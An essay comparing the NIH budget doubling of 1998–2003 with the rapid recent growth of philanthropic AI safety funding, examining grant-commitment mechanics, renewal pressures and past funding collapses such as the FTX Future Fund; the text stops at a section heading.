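# Where government science funding surges fail as analogies for AI safety

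## The NIH budget doubling and the growth of AI safety funding

In a funding surge, a research field's funding grows much faster than it did before, and often then stops growing. In one well-documented case, the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research, between 1998 and 2003. Economists have since traced several side effects to the doubling and the near-freeze that followed. AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, is now growing several times faster than NIH did in those years. Most of its grant money comes from philanthropists, and its largest funder thinks that AI able to transform the world may be only a few years away. How well the NIH experience applies to AI safety depends on whether the conditions behind each side effect also exist there.

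### How the NIH budget doubled

In the late 1990s hardly anyone in Washington opposed more money for NIH, but there was disagreement about how quickly to increase it. *Medical Research Funding* (Iglehart and Smith, 2000), a summary of a September 1999 seminar for congressional staff, reports that key legislators wanted to double the budget in five years, while the Clinton administration preferred a timetable closer to a decade. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports the reverse, that Congress asked for ten years and the administration chose five. The earlier account is probably right, since it draws on a seminar held before the dispute was settled.

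Legislators of both parties, universities, scientific societies and patient groups backed the increase. *Doubling Down* (Sampat, 2024) describes how advocates placed poll-tested messages in newspapers across the country and recruited leading scientists to make the case. They argued largely on economic grounds that medical research would reduce the losses caused by disease and support a growing life science industry. Patient groups also brought famous patients to testify before Congress. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *NIH in the Budget Doldrums*, legislators "offended no one by voting for health research."

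CancerNetwork reported that Arlen Specter, the Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee in charge of the NIH budget, complained to health groups that the Senate readily passed non-binding resolutions for huge increases but balked at taking the money from other programmes. Specter kept introducing such resolutions anyway. One in the Congressional Record (2000) called for an extra $2.7 billion in fiscal 2001, and Congress came within about $100 million of that increase.

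A few people doubted that NIH could use so much so soon. Daniel Greenberg, a newspaper columnist on the 1999 panel, said, "I don't think they can handle the money they have now." Michael Stephens, a former congressional budget staffer on the same panel, supported the increase, but he estimated that NIH would still have about $5.4 billion left for new initiatives after paying for more and larger grants, more trainees, new buildings and inflation. He suggested ideas such as a second campus on the West Coast and another 25 to 30 giant research centres. Both men were talking about absorptive capacity, which is how much money a field can spend in a year without a sharp fall in the value of what it buys.

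The doubling followed the faster timetable. President Bush asked for the last instalment in his budget request for 2003, according to NIH's *Appropriations for the National Institutes of Health, Fiscal Year 2003*, and Republicans claimed credit with a chart titled *GOP Delivers on Promise*. The yearly figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026).

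| Fiscal year | NIH budget ($bn) | Change on previous year | Budget in 2024 prices ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | +7.3% | 29.9 |
| 1999 | 15.6 | +14.3% | 33.1 |
| 2000 | 17.8 | +14.1% | 36.5 |
| 2001 | 20.5 | +14.7% | 40.5 |
| 2002 | 23.3 | +14.0% | 44.6 |
| 2003 | 27.2 | +16.5% | 50.2 |
| 2004 | 28.0 | +3.2% | 50.0 |
| 2005 | 28.6 | +2.0% | 49.1 |
| 2006 | 28.6 | −0.1% | 46.8 |
| 2007 | 29.2 | +2.2% | 46.1 |

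The last column uses a price index for biomedical research, which tracks what laboratories pay for salaries, supplies and equipment and tends to rise faster than prices in general. Freeman and Van Reenen found that the doubling amounted to real growth of 66% by that index. Real growth was 76% by ordinary consumer prices, compared with 40% over the whole previous decade.

Growth then stopped, after the Bush administration recommended a rapid slowdown and Congress largely went along with it. The 2006 cut was tiny, but it was the first in cash terms since 1970, and research costs kept rising. Freeman and Van Reenen put the real fall by 2007 at 10.9%. Later figures, which use a revised index and a slightly higher 2007 budget, put it at 8.2%. Elias Zerhouni, then NIH's director, said that even the gloomiest forecasts had not shown the budget lagging behind inflation. By 2015 the budget bought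 22.4% less than in 2003. It then grew for eight years before flattening again, and the 2026 budget still buys 10.3% less than in 2003.

### How NIH money reaches a laboratory

The side effects of the doubling came out of particular institutions, and a reader needs four of them.

The first is the appropriation, money that a legislature grants to an agency, usually one year at a time. Nearly all NIH money comes this way. Each year Congress decides how much each of the agency's institutes gets and mostly leaves the choice of projects to them. Agency staff therefore cannot know what they will have in three years and have little room to save a windfall for later. Sampat notes the pressure during the doubling "to get money out the door."

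About 82% of the NIH budget goes to researchers outside the agency, at more than 2,500 universities, hospitals and other institutions. The standard grant, the R01, funds one investigator and their laboratory, usually for about four years, on a topic the investigator proposes. Freeman and Van Reenen describe winning an R01 as critical to most academic careers in the biosciences, because it lets a young scientist run a laboratory instead of working in someone else's, and universities often expect a renewal before granting tenure. NIH has traditionally committed to fund an R01 for its full term but paid it in yearly instalments, each from that year's appropriation.

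Outside scientists do most of the judging of NIH grant applications. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* describes a two-stage review. First, a panel of researchers in the field, called a study section, scores each application on scientific merit. Then an advisory council at the relevant institute weighs that merit against the agency's priorities, and the institute's director makes the final decision.

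Graduate students and postdocs do most of the hands-on work in a funded laboratory. A postdoc is a researcher who has a doctorate and holds a temporary post under a senior scientist, in principle as preparation for running a laboratory. When grants increase, senior scientists hire more postdocs, which they can do within months, but permanent academic posts appear much more slowly.

Federal research spending also jumped between 1956 and 1962, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, and Freeman and Van Reenen mention smaller increases for the Apollo programme, the War on Cancer and nanotechnology. NIH had a second, much shorter surge in 2009, when the economic stimulus gave it over $10 billion on top of its regular budget, an extra third in a single year. The 1998–2003 doubling is the better comparison for a growing field because the money kept rising long enough for people to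 build careers on it.

### Who pays for AI safety

Some AI safety researchers try to train AI models to pursue the aims people intend for them, while others design safeguards that would still hold if a model worked against its operators. Still others study what goes on inside models or test them for dangerous abilities before release. The field also includes security, policy research and what funders call fieldbuilding, meaning the courses, fellowships and events that bring new people in. Roughly a thousand people worked full time in AI safety in 2025, while NIH grants support more than 300,000.

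The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, although other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, reported that it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

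Coefficient Giving's leaders did not expect this even six months earlier. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), from March, warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could grow later. The letter also shows how recent the field's growth is. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project at Stanford that planned to train software engineers for safety careers. The project, whose first cohort had five fellows, became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year.

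Other funders are growing quickly too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a small online grantmaking platform, lists what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
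| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million and $1.85 billion. These totals are uncertain because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice when funders give to one another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Oehlsen's because it is the sum of all grants in two of the organisation's public lists. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, had published no list of the relevant grants by November, and its programme also covers biological defences and the effects of AI on young people. The separate rows can also be misleading, because some share a donor. Moskovitz is funding nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing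 Fund's main 2026 round and also backs Lightcone Commons.

The table also leaves out safety spending by frontier labs and by some governments. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay their own safety researchers from company budgets. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research projects in its first round. The project also draws on private money, with £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

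A single research group may draw on nearly all of these funding sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the safety organisation's announcement, thanks Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a research centre and an industry-backed fund for one year's commitments.

### How the two growth rates compare

From 1998 to 2003, the NIH budget grew by an average of 14.7% a year before adjusting for inflation. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments grew by 109% in 2025 and would have to grow by about another 185% to reach $1 billion in 2026. That would be a sixfold rise in two years, which would have taken NIH thirteen years at 14.7% a year.

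In absolute terms, the NIH increase was larger. The first year of the doubling alone added almost $2 billion to the NIH budget, more than the funders in Manifund's table together expect to give to AI safety in 2026, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is about a fiftieth of this year's NIH budget. AI safety funding can easily grow by high percentages because it starts from a small base. The field's small size also means it could in principle hire from much larger neighbouring fields, such as machine learning and mathematics, without emptying them, whereas the field NIH funded was already large in 1998. However, a field of a thousand people has few experienced managers and mentors for newcomers, and money cannot produce more of them in two years.

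NIH's figure is a year's budget, while Coefficient Giving's is a year's commitments, some of which cover several years. Over $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is spread over two years, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is spread over three. Part of the 2026 total will therefore pay salaries in 2027 and later, so actual spending in the field is rising more slowly than commitments. Even if only half of the billion reached grantees within the year, and all of the 2024 money did, spending would still have tripled in two years. A bigger unknown is AI companies' own safety spending, which might have grown faster or slower than the grants, so the sixfold figure describes the main outside funder and not the whole field.

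AI safety also differs from NIH in that its funding has not yet stopped growing. Its funders are still where NIH was in about 2000, with money rising and plans growing to match.

### What might carry over

Economists have mostly applied the lesson of the doubling to other government science budgets. Freeman and Van Reenen wrote about a proposal to double federal spending on the physical sciences, and published a shorter version for a policy audience, *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology. Jaffe, in *Double research funding?*, asked whether the National Science Foundation was about to repeat NIH's mistake. Sampat responded to a call to double NIH's budget a second time. In AI safety, explicit appeals to the NIH case seem to be rare. People in the field do worry about growing too fast, but they tend to argue from first principles or cite other history. *Industrializing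 a small field*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, presents the Manhattan Project as a good example of turning a small community into an industry. The NIH analogy is still worth testing because it is the kind of precedent a science economist would raise on first seeing the numbers above.

Five effects are candidates for carrying over:

1. New grants collapse when growth stops, because promises from earlier years have first claim on the budget.
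2. Trainees who joined during the boom outnumber the posts open to them afterwards.
3. Part of the new money goes into higher pay for people who would have done the work anyway.
4. Applications multiply until reviewers can no longer give them proper attention.
5. The projects that win funding only because the budget grew may be weaker than the rest. Even for NIH, economists dispute how much extra science the doubling bought.

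Freeman and Van Reenen attribute much of the damage to adjustment costs, the extra costs of growing quickly, such as disrupting laboratories and hiring many people at once. Any fast-growing field seems likely to face these costs. The five effects are less general, and AI safety differs from government-funded medical research in four ways that bear on them.

One difference is the source of the money. Congress, which had many other claims on its money, set the NIH budget every year. AI safety depends on a handful of donors, who can promise several years of support at once but can also change their minds without a vote. Coefficient Giving expects more such donors soon, many of them enriched by the AI boom.

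The two fields also have different job markets. A biomedical postdoc in 2004 was typically waiting for one of a limited number of academic posts, whereas many AI safety researchers can go to an AI company instead. Coefficient Giving reports that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year on an AI company's safety team.

Expecting AI to transform the world within a few years changes which spending counts as wasteful. Nobody at NIH thought that medical research done after 2010 might come too late to matter. Oehlsen gives short AI timelines as a main reason for urgency, though she is uncertain about them and says most of the work would be worth doing anyway.

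AI safety has no settled system of peer review for grants. Coefficient Giving has been deliberately shortening its process, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It recently approved a $10 million grant twelve days after the first conversation. The money is for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, to set up an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

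## Why new grants collapse when a budget stops growing

When its budget stops growing, NIH cuts back on new grants first because it must keep paying the yearly instalments on old ones. In *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, Berg compares each multi-year grant to a mortgage. Berg, who ran one of NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011, estimates that NIH starts each year with about three-quarters of its grant money already promised.

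### How old grants magnify a budget change

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012), in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, put this mechanism into a simple equation. They assume that every grant lasts four years and pays the same amount each year. If B(y) is the research budget in year y, and F(y) is the money left for the first instalments of new grants, then

F(y) = B(y) − [F(y−1) + F(y−2) + F(y−3)]

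The bracket contains the instalments due on grants from the previous three years. With a steady budget of $10 billion, these instalments take $7.5 billion, leaving $2.5 billion for new grants. Suppose Congress then raises the budget by 20%, to $12 billion. The old grants cost no more, so all of the extra $2 billion goes to new ones. Money for new grants rises by 80%, from $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion.

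The same reasoning works for other grant lengths. If grants last τ years on average and the budget is steady, new grants receive 1/τ of the budget each year. A budget change of X% falls entirely on that share, so money for new grants changes by τX%. Larson and colleagues call this the Rule of τ. It also applies to cuts until no money remains for new grants, which happens at a 25% cut if grants last four years.

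The rule assumes a steady budget beforehand, so it does not directly describe the end of several years of growth. A rearrangement of the equation does. Last year's budget paid for the three groups of grants that are still running and one group that has since expired. Subtracting last year's budget from this year's therefore gives

F(y) = F(y−4) + [B(y) − B(y−1)]

In other words, money for new grants comes from expiring grants and from growth in the budget. When growth stops, only the expiring grants are left. Larson and colleagues worked through a doubling from $10 billion to $20 billion in equal steps:

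| Year | Budget ($bn) | Owed on old grants ($bn) | Left for new grants ($bn) | Change in new-grant money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | – |
| 1999 | 12 | 7.5 | 4.5 | +80% |
| 2000 | 14 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 0% |
| 2001 | 16 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 0% |
| 2002 | 18 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 0% |
| 2003 | 20 | 13.5 | 6.5 | +44% |
| 2004 | 20 | 15.5 | 4.5 | −31% |
| 2005 | 20 | 15.5 | 4.5 | 0% |

New-grant money falls by 31% in 2004 although nobody has cut the budget. It is still 80% higher than in 1998, but a scientist whose grant expires in 2004 has to seek a new one just after the peak. If the budget instead grows by a constant 14.9% a year, the first jump in new-grant money is smaller, at 59%, but the fall at the end is larger, at 36%.

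A one-year windfall is worse. If the budget rises by 25% for a single year and then returns to normal, new-grant money doubles that year and drops to zero the next. The pattern then repeats every four years, when the large group of grants expires. NIH's 2009 stimulus money was such a windfall, and Larson and colleagues believed that many universities were suffering from its after-effects by 2012.

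### What happened at NIH

The real swings were smaller. The table below compares the actual changes in new-grant money with those the equation gives for NIH's spending on research project grants, the category that includes the R01. The calculation assumes a steady budget before 1999 and, for 2004 and 2005, that spending on project grants grew as fast as the whole NIH budget.

| Year | Project grants ($bn) | Change in new-grant money, by the equation | Actual change |
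|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8.6 | +47% | +31% |
| 2000 | 10.0 | +18% | +16% |
| 2001 | 11.3 | −3% | +4% |
| 2002 | 12.6 | 0% | +5% |
| 2003 | 13.8 | +25% | +10% |
| 2004 | 14.2 (assumed) | −6% | +2% |
| 2005 | 14.5 (assumed) | −7% | −5% |

The equation roughly reproduces the shape, with a big jump in 1999, another rise in 2003 and a fall once growth has slowed. Larson and colleagues also found that the share of project-grant money going to older awards dropped well below 75% early in the doubling and rose above it after 2003. Tham's *Booms and Busts in NIH Funding* plots NIH's figures for R01s and shows that money for new and renewed grants swung more than the total.

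The example's 31% fall is larger than NIH's 5% fall mostly because the example's budget goes from growing by $2 billion a year to not growing at all, whereas Congress still gave NIH small increases in 2004 and 2005. With those increases, the equation gives a fall of only 6% or 7%.

NIH's own decisions probably explain much of the rest. Berg tested a similar model against the number of grants NIH awarded, and it tracked the yearly ups and downs well except between 2000 and 2006. In those years many of NIH's institutes used the extra money to start large team projects, often costing several million dollars each, so NIH awarded fewer ordinary grants than the model implies. NIH also raised the average size of its grants early in the boom and reduced it a few years later, which steadied the number of grants. Even so, competing R01s, meaning new grants and renewals that had to go through review,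 rose 15% during the doubling and then fell 20% in three years. That would leave about 8% fewer than before the doubling.

NIH can also pay less than it promised. Larson and colleagues calculated in 2012 that a planned 7.8% cut to federal research budgets would reduce new-grant money by 31%. When a smaller cut came, NIH made fewer new grants but also trimmed grants it had already approved. Sally Rockey, then a deputy director of NIH, said in an NPR story that the agency was well aware of such swings and took steps to limit them.

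### The laboratories universities built

Universities made the end of the boom harder by expanding as if the growth would last. *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (Gomez Diaz, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson, 2012) reports that many universities spent their own money on new laboratories, expecting future NIH grants to pay for running them. They also hired more faculty, took on more graduate students and postdocs, and pressed their researchers to bring in more grants. The evidence is mostly press coverage from the time, so it is hard to say how much universities overbuilt.

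The amplifier may have encouraged this. In the example above, new-grant money jumps from $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion in the first year, but a steady budget of $12 billion could support only $3 billion of new grants a year. The higher figure lasts through 2002 only because Congress adds another $2 billion every year. A dean who expected it to last would build too much. Gomez Diaz and colleagues argue that the expanded system needed budget increases of about 15% a year to remain stable, which nobody in government had intended to provide.

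Buildings and permanent staff also last much longer than a four-year grant. When funding stopped growing, universities could not shrink as quickly as they had grown, and their researchers kept applying for grants to keep the buildings in use.

### Ways to soften the fall

Larson and colleagues used a spreadsheet to look for a gentler way to double the budget in five years. The best path was S-shaped, with small increases at the start and end and larger ones in between. The budget goes from $10 billion to 11.0, 13.5, 16.0, 18.5 and finally $20 billion. New-grant money rises in two steps from $2.5 billion to $5 billion, the amount a steady $20 billion budget can support, and stays there instead of falling at the end. Its largest yearly jump is 42% instead of 80%. Researchers lose little money, since the budgets for 1999 to 2002 add up to $59.1 billion instead of $60 billion.

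NIH could also have mixed its grant lengths, so that fewer old grants were still running when growth stopped. The search found that introducing some three-year and five-year grants from 1999 would have cut the final fall from 31% to 2%, though the first jump would still have been 80%. To shrink that jump too, NIH would have had to start in 1995, before it knew a doubling was coming. Combining mixed lengths with a smoother budget from 1999 would have limited the largest jump to 36% and removed the fall.

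A simpler remedy would be to save some of the money from good years, but NIH "can't carry over," as Larson told NPR, because federal law makes it spend each year's budget.

Paying each grant in full up front would also stop budget changes from causing larger swings in new grants, because nothing would be left to pay in later years. A 20% rise in the budget would then produce a 20% rise in new grants, and a flat budget would keep them flat. NIH has recently moved in this direction. *NIH Forward Funding*, a guide from the Association of American Medical Colleges, quotes the agency's explanation that old projects would no longer take up large parts of each year's budget.

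Paying for grants up front reduces the number of new grants at first, because a four-year grant costs about four times as much in its first year. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) estimates that NIH paid up front for 10% of competing project grants in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 22% in 2026. The number of competitive awards of all kinds fell by 19% in 2025, then recovered to within 2% of the 2024 level. Other disruptions at NIH make it hard to say how much of the fall came from paying up front. Some recovery would be expected, though, because grants that NIH paid for in full in 2025 needed no money in 2026. Berg calculated that this alone would allow about 600 more new grants that year. Congress has limited NIH's use of up-front payment for 2026, but the administration wants to extend it to all competing project grants in 2027.

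### How a foundation pays for a grant

Most large AI safety funders already come closer to counting a grant's full cost up front. Under normal accounting rules, a foundation that promises $500,000 over several years without conditions records the whole amount as an expense in the year of the promise (PKF O'Connor Davies, *Conditional Versus Unconditional Multi Year Grants*, 2026). Later instalments reduce what the foundation owes but do not count as new grants. The rules differ if the grantee has to meet a measurable condition before receiving the money.

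Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, follows this pattern. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its tax return for the year to June 2023, shows that it recorded $369 million in grants across all causes but paid out only $321 million. Over the same year, its promised but unpaid grants grew from $141 million to $188 million.

Good Ventures has plenty of money to cover its promises, although recording a cost does not set cash aside. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of its tax filings, lists June 2024 assets of $7.9 billion and total liabilities of $175 million, about 2% of assets. Its promises have probably grown a lot since then, but another $500 million in unpaid AI grants would equal only about 6% of those assets. NIH, by contrast, must spend three-quarters of its grant money each year on old promises.

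Coefficient Giving reports its yearly totals as commitments, which suggests that it also plans in commitments. Good Ventures or donor-advised funds (charitable accounts at larger charities) usually pay the grants on its recommendation. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* says that more than 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approves eventually receive funding. In 2024, American nonprofits typically got their money 22 days after formal approval, although some grants involve several payments.

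Coefficient Giving seems to be paying its three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI in yearly instalments. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the total. The funder also paid an earlier grant annually, giving an Oxford research centre about $3.1 million over five years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute*. To a grantee, these instalments look like NIH's, but Coefficient Giving has already counted their cost.

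Other AI safety funding creates fewer commitments for future budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Epoch two separate donations, $195,000 in May 2026 and $451,000 in October. The joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation offers funding for a single year's work, so it would also leave few instalments for later budgets to pay. A government programme that made four-year awards from annual appropriations would have the same problem as NIH, but such programmes supply a small part of the field's money today.

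### What happens when commitments stop growing

Coefficient Giving's commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $1,000 million in 2026 illustrate this difference. If commitments then stayed at $1,000 million a year, and every grant lasted two years, with half paid in the year of approval and half in the next, payments in 2025 would be half of 168 plus half of 351, or about $260 million. Payments would rise to $676 million in 2026 and $1,000 million in 2027.

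Grantees would therefore receive 48% more money in 2027, the first year in which new commitments held steady instead of growing. If the funder stopped making grants altogether in 2027, grantees would still receive $500 million that year from promises made in 2026. The delay between promise and payment, which hurts NIH applicants, would give AI safety groups a year's warning.

A foundation can create NIH's problem for itself if it instead limits the cash it pays out each year. Suppose payments had to stay at the 2026 level of $676 million. In 2027 the second halves of the 2026 grants would take $500 million, leaving $176 million for the first halves of new ones. The foundation could make only $351 million in new commitments, 65% less than the year before.

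A large fall in a donor's wealth could have a similar effect. In many US states a promise to pay an unconditional multi-year grant is legally binding, and the Council on Foundations' *Multi-Year Grants* warns that a foundation often cannot withdraw it just because its assets have fallen. The foundation would have to save money mostly by cutting new grants. This matters more as unpaid promises grow relative to the donor's wealth.

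### The squeeze at renewal

Paying for grants up front does not settle what happens when they end. An AI safety group with 40 staff still has 40 staff when its two-year grant runs out, and it will usually ask for another. If Coefficient Giving renews every grant at its old size, the money left for newcomers looks like this:

| Year | New commitments ($m) | Payments ($m) | Renewals of grants from two years before ($m) | Left for newcomers ($m) |
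|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,000 | 676 | 168 | 832 |
| 2027 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 351 | 649 |
| 2028 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

In 2026 and 2027 there is plenty of money for newcomers because the grants up for renewal date from before the surge. By 2028 the first billion-dollar group of grants is up for renewal, and renewing it leaves nothing for newcomers. Total commitments stay the same, so the yearly total alone would not show the problem.

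Mixing grant lengths would help for a while, as it does in the NIH model. If half of each year's money went to two-year grants and half to three-year grants, newcomers would still get about $325 million in 2028, but nothing in 2029.

The actual grants are a similar mixture. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million covers two years, so it probably ends in 2028. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a three-year, $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI from September 2025, which should also end in 2028. Epoch's three-year grant runs until about October 2029. To continue at their present yearly rates, the three groups would together need more than $65 million a year. Coefficient Giving has also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is nearly as much as it committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2024.

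Grantees may even want more than a renewal at the old size. Epoch received about $23 million from Coefficient Giving between the start of 2023 and July 2026, only slightly more than its latest instalment. If other groups also ask for more at renewal, a budget that stays at $1 billion would not be enough even for the existing grantees.

But funders choose whether to renew a grant. NIH almost always pays the later instalments of a grant (Berg puts the share at 98–99%), and a scientist competes again only when the full term ends. Coefficient Giving likewise investigates again as a renewable grant nears its end, and it has no obligation to renew. Renewals in AI safety therefore most closely resemble the competition for NIH renewals, but AI safety mostly lacks the automatic yearly payments that made that competition so severe.

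Turning groups down will be harder if they have grown a lot in the meantime. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, and Coefficient Giving often encourages its grantees to plan for bigger budgets, including higher salaries and more computing power. Universities expanded in a similar way during the NIH doubling, but they were spending their own money on a guess about what NIH would do, while these groups are growing at their funder's suggestion with a grant already approved. The groups are also mostly adding staff and rented computing power, which they can cut more easily than a university can get rid of a building.

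Coefficient Giving is nevertheless making a bet like the one the universities made. It wants a larger field partly so that organisations are ready if many new donors arrive, though it admits it does not know how much money will come or when. If the donors do arrive, they can pay for renewals, leaving some of Coefficient Giving's money for newcomers. If they don't, the field will have grown in expectation of money that never came, and groups will compete for renewals much as NIH's scientists did after 2003.

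Groups that receive general support may be able to save some of it for a year when funding is short, which NIH cannot do with its appropriation. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* says that grantees must return unspent money from grants for specific projects unless they get an extension, but this rule does not cover general support. Epoch lists its latest grant as general support.

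The funder could also make refusals gentler, but this would leave less money for new grants. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* says that its farm animal team often gives one more year of funding, at the same yearly rate, when it decides not to renew a grant. Suppose the AI teams did this in 2028 for half of the $1,000 million in expiring grants. Refusing those renewals would free $500 million, but the extra year would cost $250 million, so newcomers would get only $250 million in the first year. This is still a fall of more than 60% from 2027, but the groups losing their funding would have time to find other donors or close in an orderly way.

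## Who can end the growth: legislatures, a few donors and AI company shares

Congress ended the NIH doubling slowly and in public. A president normally sends Congress a budget request early in the year for a fiscal year that begins in October, so universities could read the Bush administration's plan for a slowdown months before it took effect and had time to lobby against it. The damage was also gradual, with rising research costs reducing the budget's purchasing power over about twelve years.

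Government money has become less predictable since then. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than two thousand NIH grants partway through, although Congress had not cut the budget. The grantees could appeal to judges and legislators, and courts restored some of the grants. An AI safety group that loses its donor has no one to appeal to. A donor's fortune can also shrink because share prices fall, without anyone deciding to cut funding.

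### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already been through one very sudden halt in funding. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away most of his fortune. In February 2022 its charitable arm opened the Future Fund to pay for work on AI safety, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

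For a few months AI safety seemed to have perhaps twice as much money as before. Some people who had been working in well-paid jobs in order to donate quit to start safety organisations. Then FTX's customers rushed to withdraw money that the exchange did not have. The Future Fund's staff resigned together on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Nobody seems to have counted the people who had changed careers because of this money, but one guess within the field is that there were hundreds.

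Funding then fell back to roughly its earlier level, but more people were now doing the work and competing for the money, so the remaining funders could be much choosier. NIH applicants were in a similar position after 2003, though their boom had lasted five years, compared with nine months for this one.

A foundation's instalments normally give grantees some warning before funding ends, but FTX's promises gave none because there was no money behind them. Grantees also risked losing money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's lawyers can try to recover recent gifts for its creditors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that this happened to Future Fund grants. FTX's lawyers questioned $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had received in 2022.

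The field's other large funder was badly placed to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) got most of its money from a Facebook fortune, and shares in Facebook's parent company lost almost two-thirds of their value during 2022. It paused most new commitments on AI and other long-term risks while it decided how much to raise its standards. Ajeya Cotra, who had started making its technical AI safety grants only that autumn, spent until late January on emergency grants to groups hurt by FTX's collapse. The programme had lacked a single person in charge since 2021, so FTX's failure also took up much of Open Philanthropy's attention.

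### Good Ventures' withdrawals

A donor can also withdraw funding while still rich. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several categories of work, which Ben Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described in January 2025. They included many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, and research on whether digital minds could have feelings. They also included organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as the forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups.

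Good Ventures still had plenty of money, and Coefficient Giving's AI commitments more than doubled the following year. A group in one of the excluded categories therefore faced a complete halt during a boom. The closest equivalent at NIH would be closing one institute while the total budget kept rising, which would be hard to do without a long public argument.

Other donors seem to have replaced only part of this money. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its marginal AI safety grants from Good Ventures' money, because they include work that Good Ventures is badly placed to fund. If other donors had replaced all the money, such opportunities should have become scarce. However, some of the money may have returned through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has long supported rationalist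 groups and through which Moskovitz also gives.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Research on large AI models needs computing power as much as it needs salaries, so this was in effect a research budget.

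The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the ten-month-old team within days. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and people who knew its work told reporters that it never received anything close to 20%. In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team and gave the members other jobs. That handful of people had mostly explained the company's mission to its staff and the public, so the loss to research was small.

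Cuts like these are hard to see from outside because AI companies don't publish their safety budgets. Outsiders learned about the Superalignment team's shortage largely because people resigned. But the team's researchers were better off than the Future Fund's grantees. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead similar work, and OpenAI moved many of the others to different research groups.

### How much depends on one funder

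Todd estimated in the same month that Good Ventures provided over half of philanthropic money for AI safety, through what is now Coefficient Giving. Many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from this source. More recently, Manifund put Coefficient Giving's share of the funders' total at 72% for 2025 and forecast about 54% for 2026.

Its share is falling although its giving is more than doubling, because other funders are growing faster. Counting Moskovitz's gifts to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons would raise his share by a few points, while excluding other donors' money given through Coefficient Giving would lower it.

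A field that gets half its money from one funder is vulnerable. The obvious remedy is more donors, but the largest group of possible new donors owes its wealth to AI companies.

### The Anthropic listing

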